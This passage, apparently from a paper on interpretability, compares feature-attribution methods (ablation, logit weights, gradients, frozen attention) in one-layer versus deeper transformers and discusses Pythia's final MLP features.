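| Removing a feature and running the rest of the model | gives its total effect on that text | unchanged, but combines all paths |
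| Logit weights of an MLP feature | its whole effect, up to layer normalisation | the whole effect in layer 6, one of 243 paths in layer 1 |
| Gradient of a difference between two logits | exact for MLP features, up to layer normalisation | an approximation before layer 6, weakest in early layers |
| Freezing attention patterns | makes attention linear | same for attention, but the MLPs between layers also need transcoders |
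| Reading attention scores from a table of tokens | works for every head | works only in layer 1, with scores that also depend on distance |
| Adding up the separate effects of features in one layer | works for the logits | fails where later neurons or attention scores combine them |
| Listing every path from tokens to logits as a fixed table | works without an MLP | fails |

Logit weights are often still useful in the middle layers, since the direct path can be a large part of a feature's effect. An easy way to check them is to remove the feature while the model processes a sample of texts and see which tokens' logits change most. If those tokens also have the largest logit weights, the direct path is probably a fair guide. Otherwise, later layers contribute substantially to the feature's effect, and the explanation has to trace the circuit through them.

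The last MLP of a Pythia model is the closest match to the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, because its features also reach the logits by a single path. But the logit weights of these features explain only their effect on the logits. In Pythia-12B, their activations may depend on computation in any of the 35 earlier layers.
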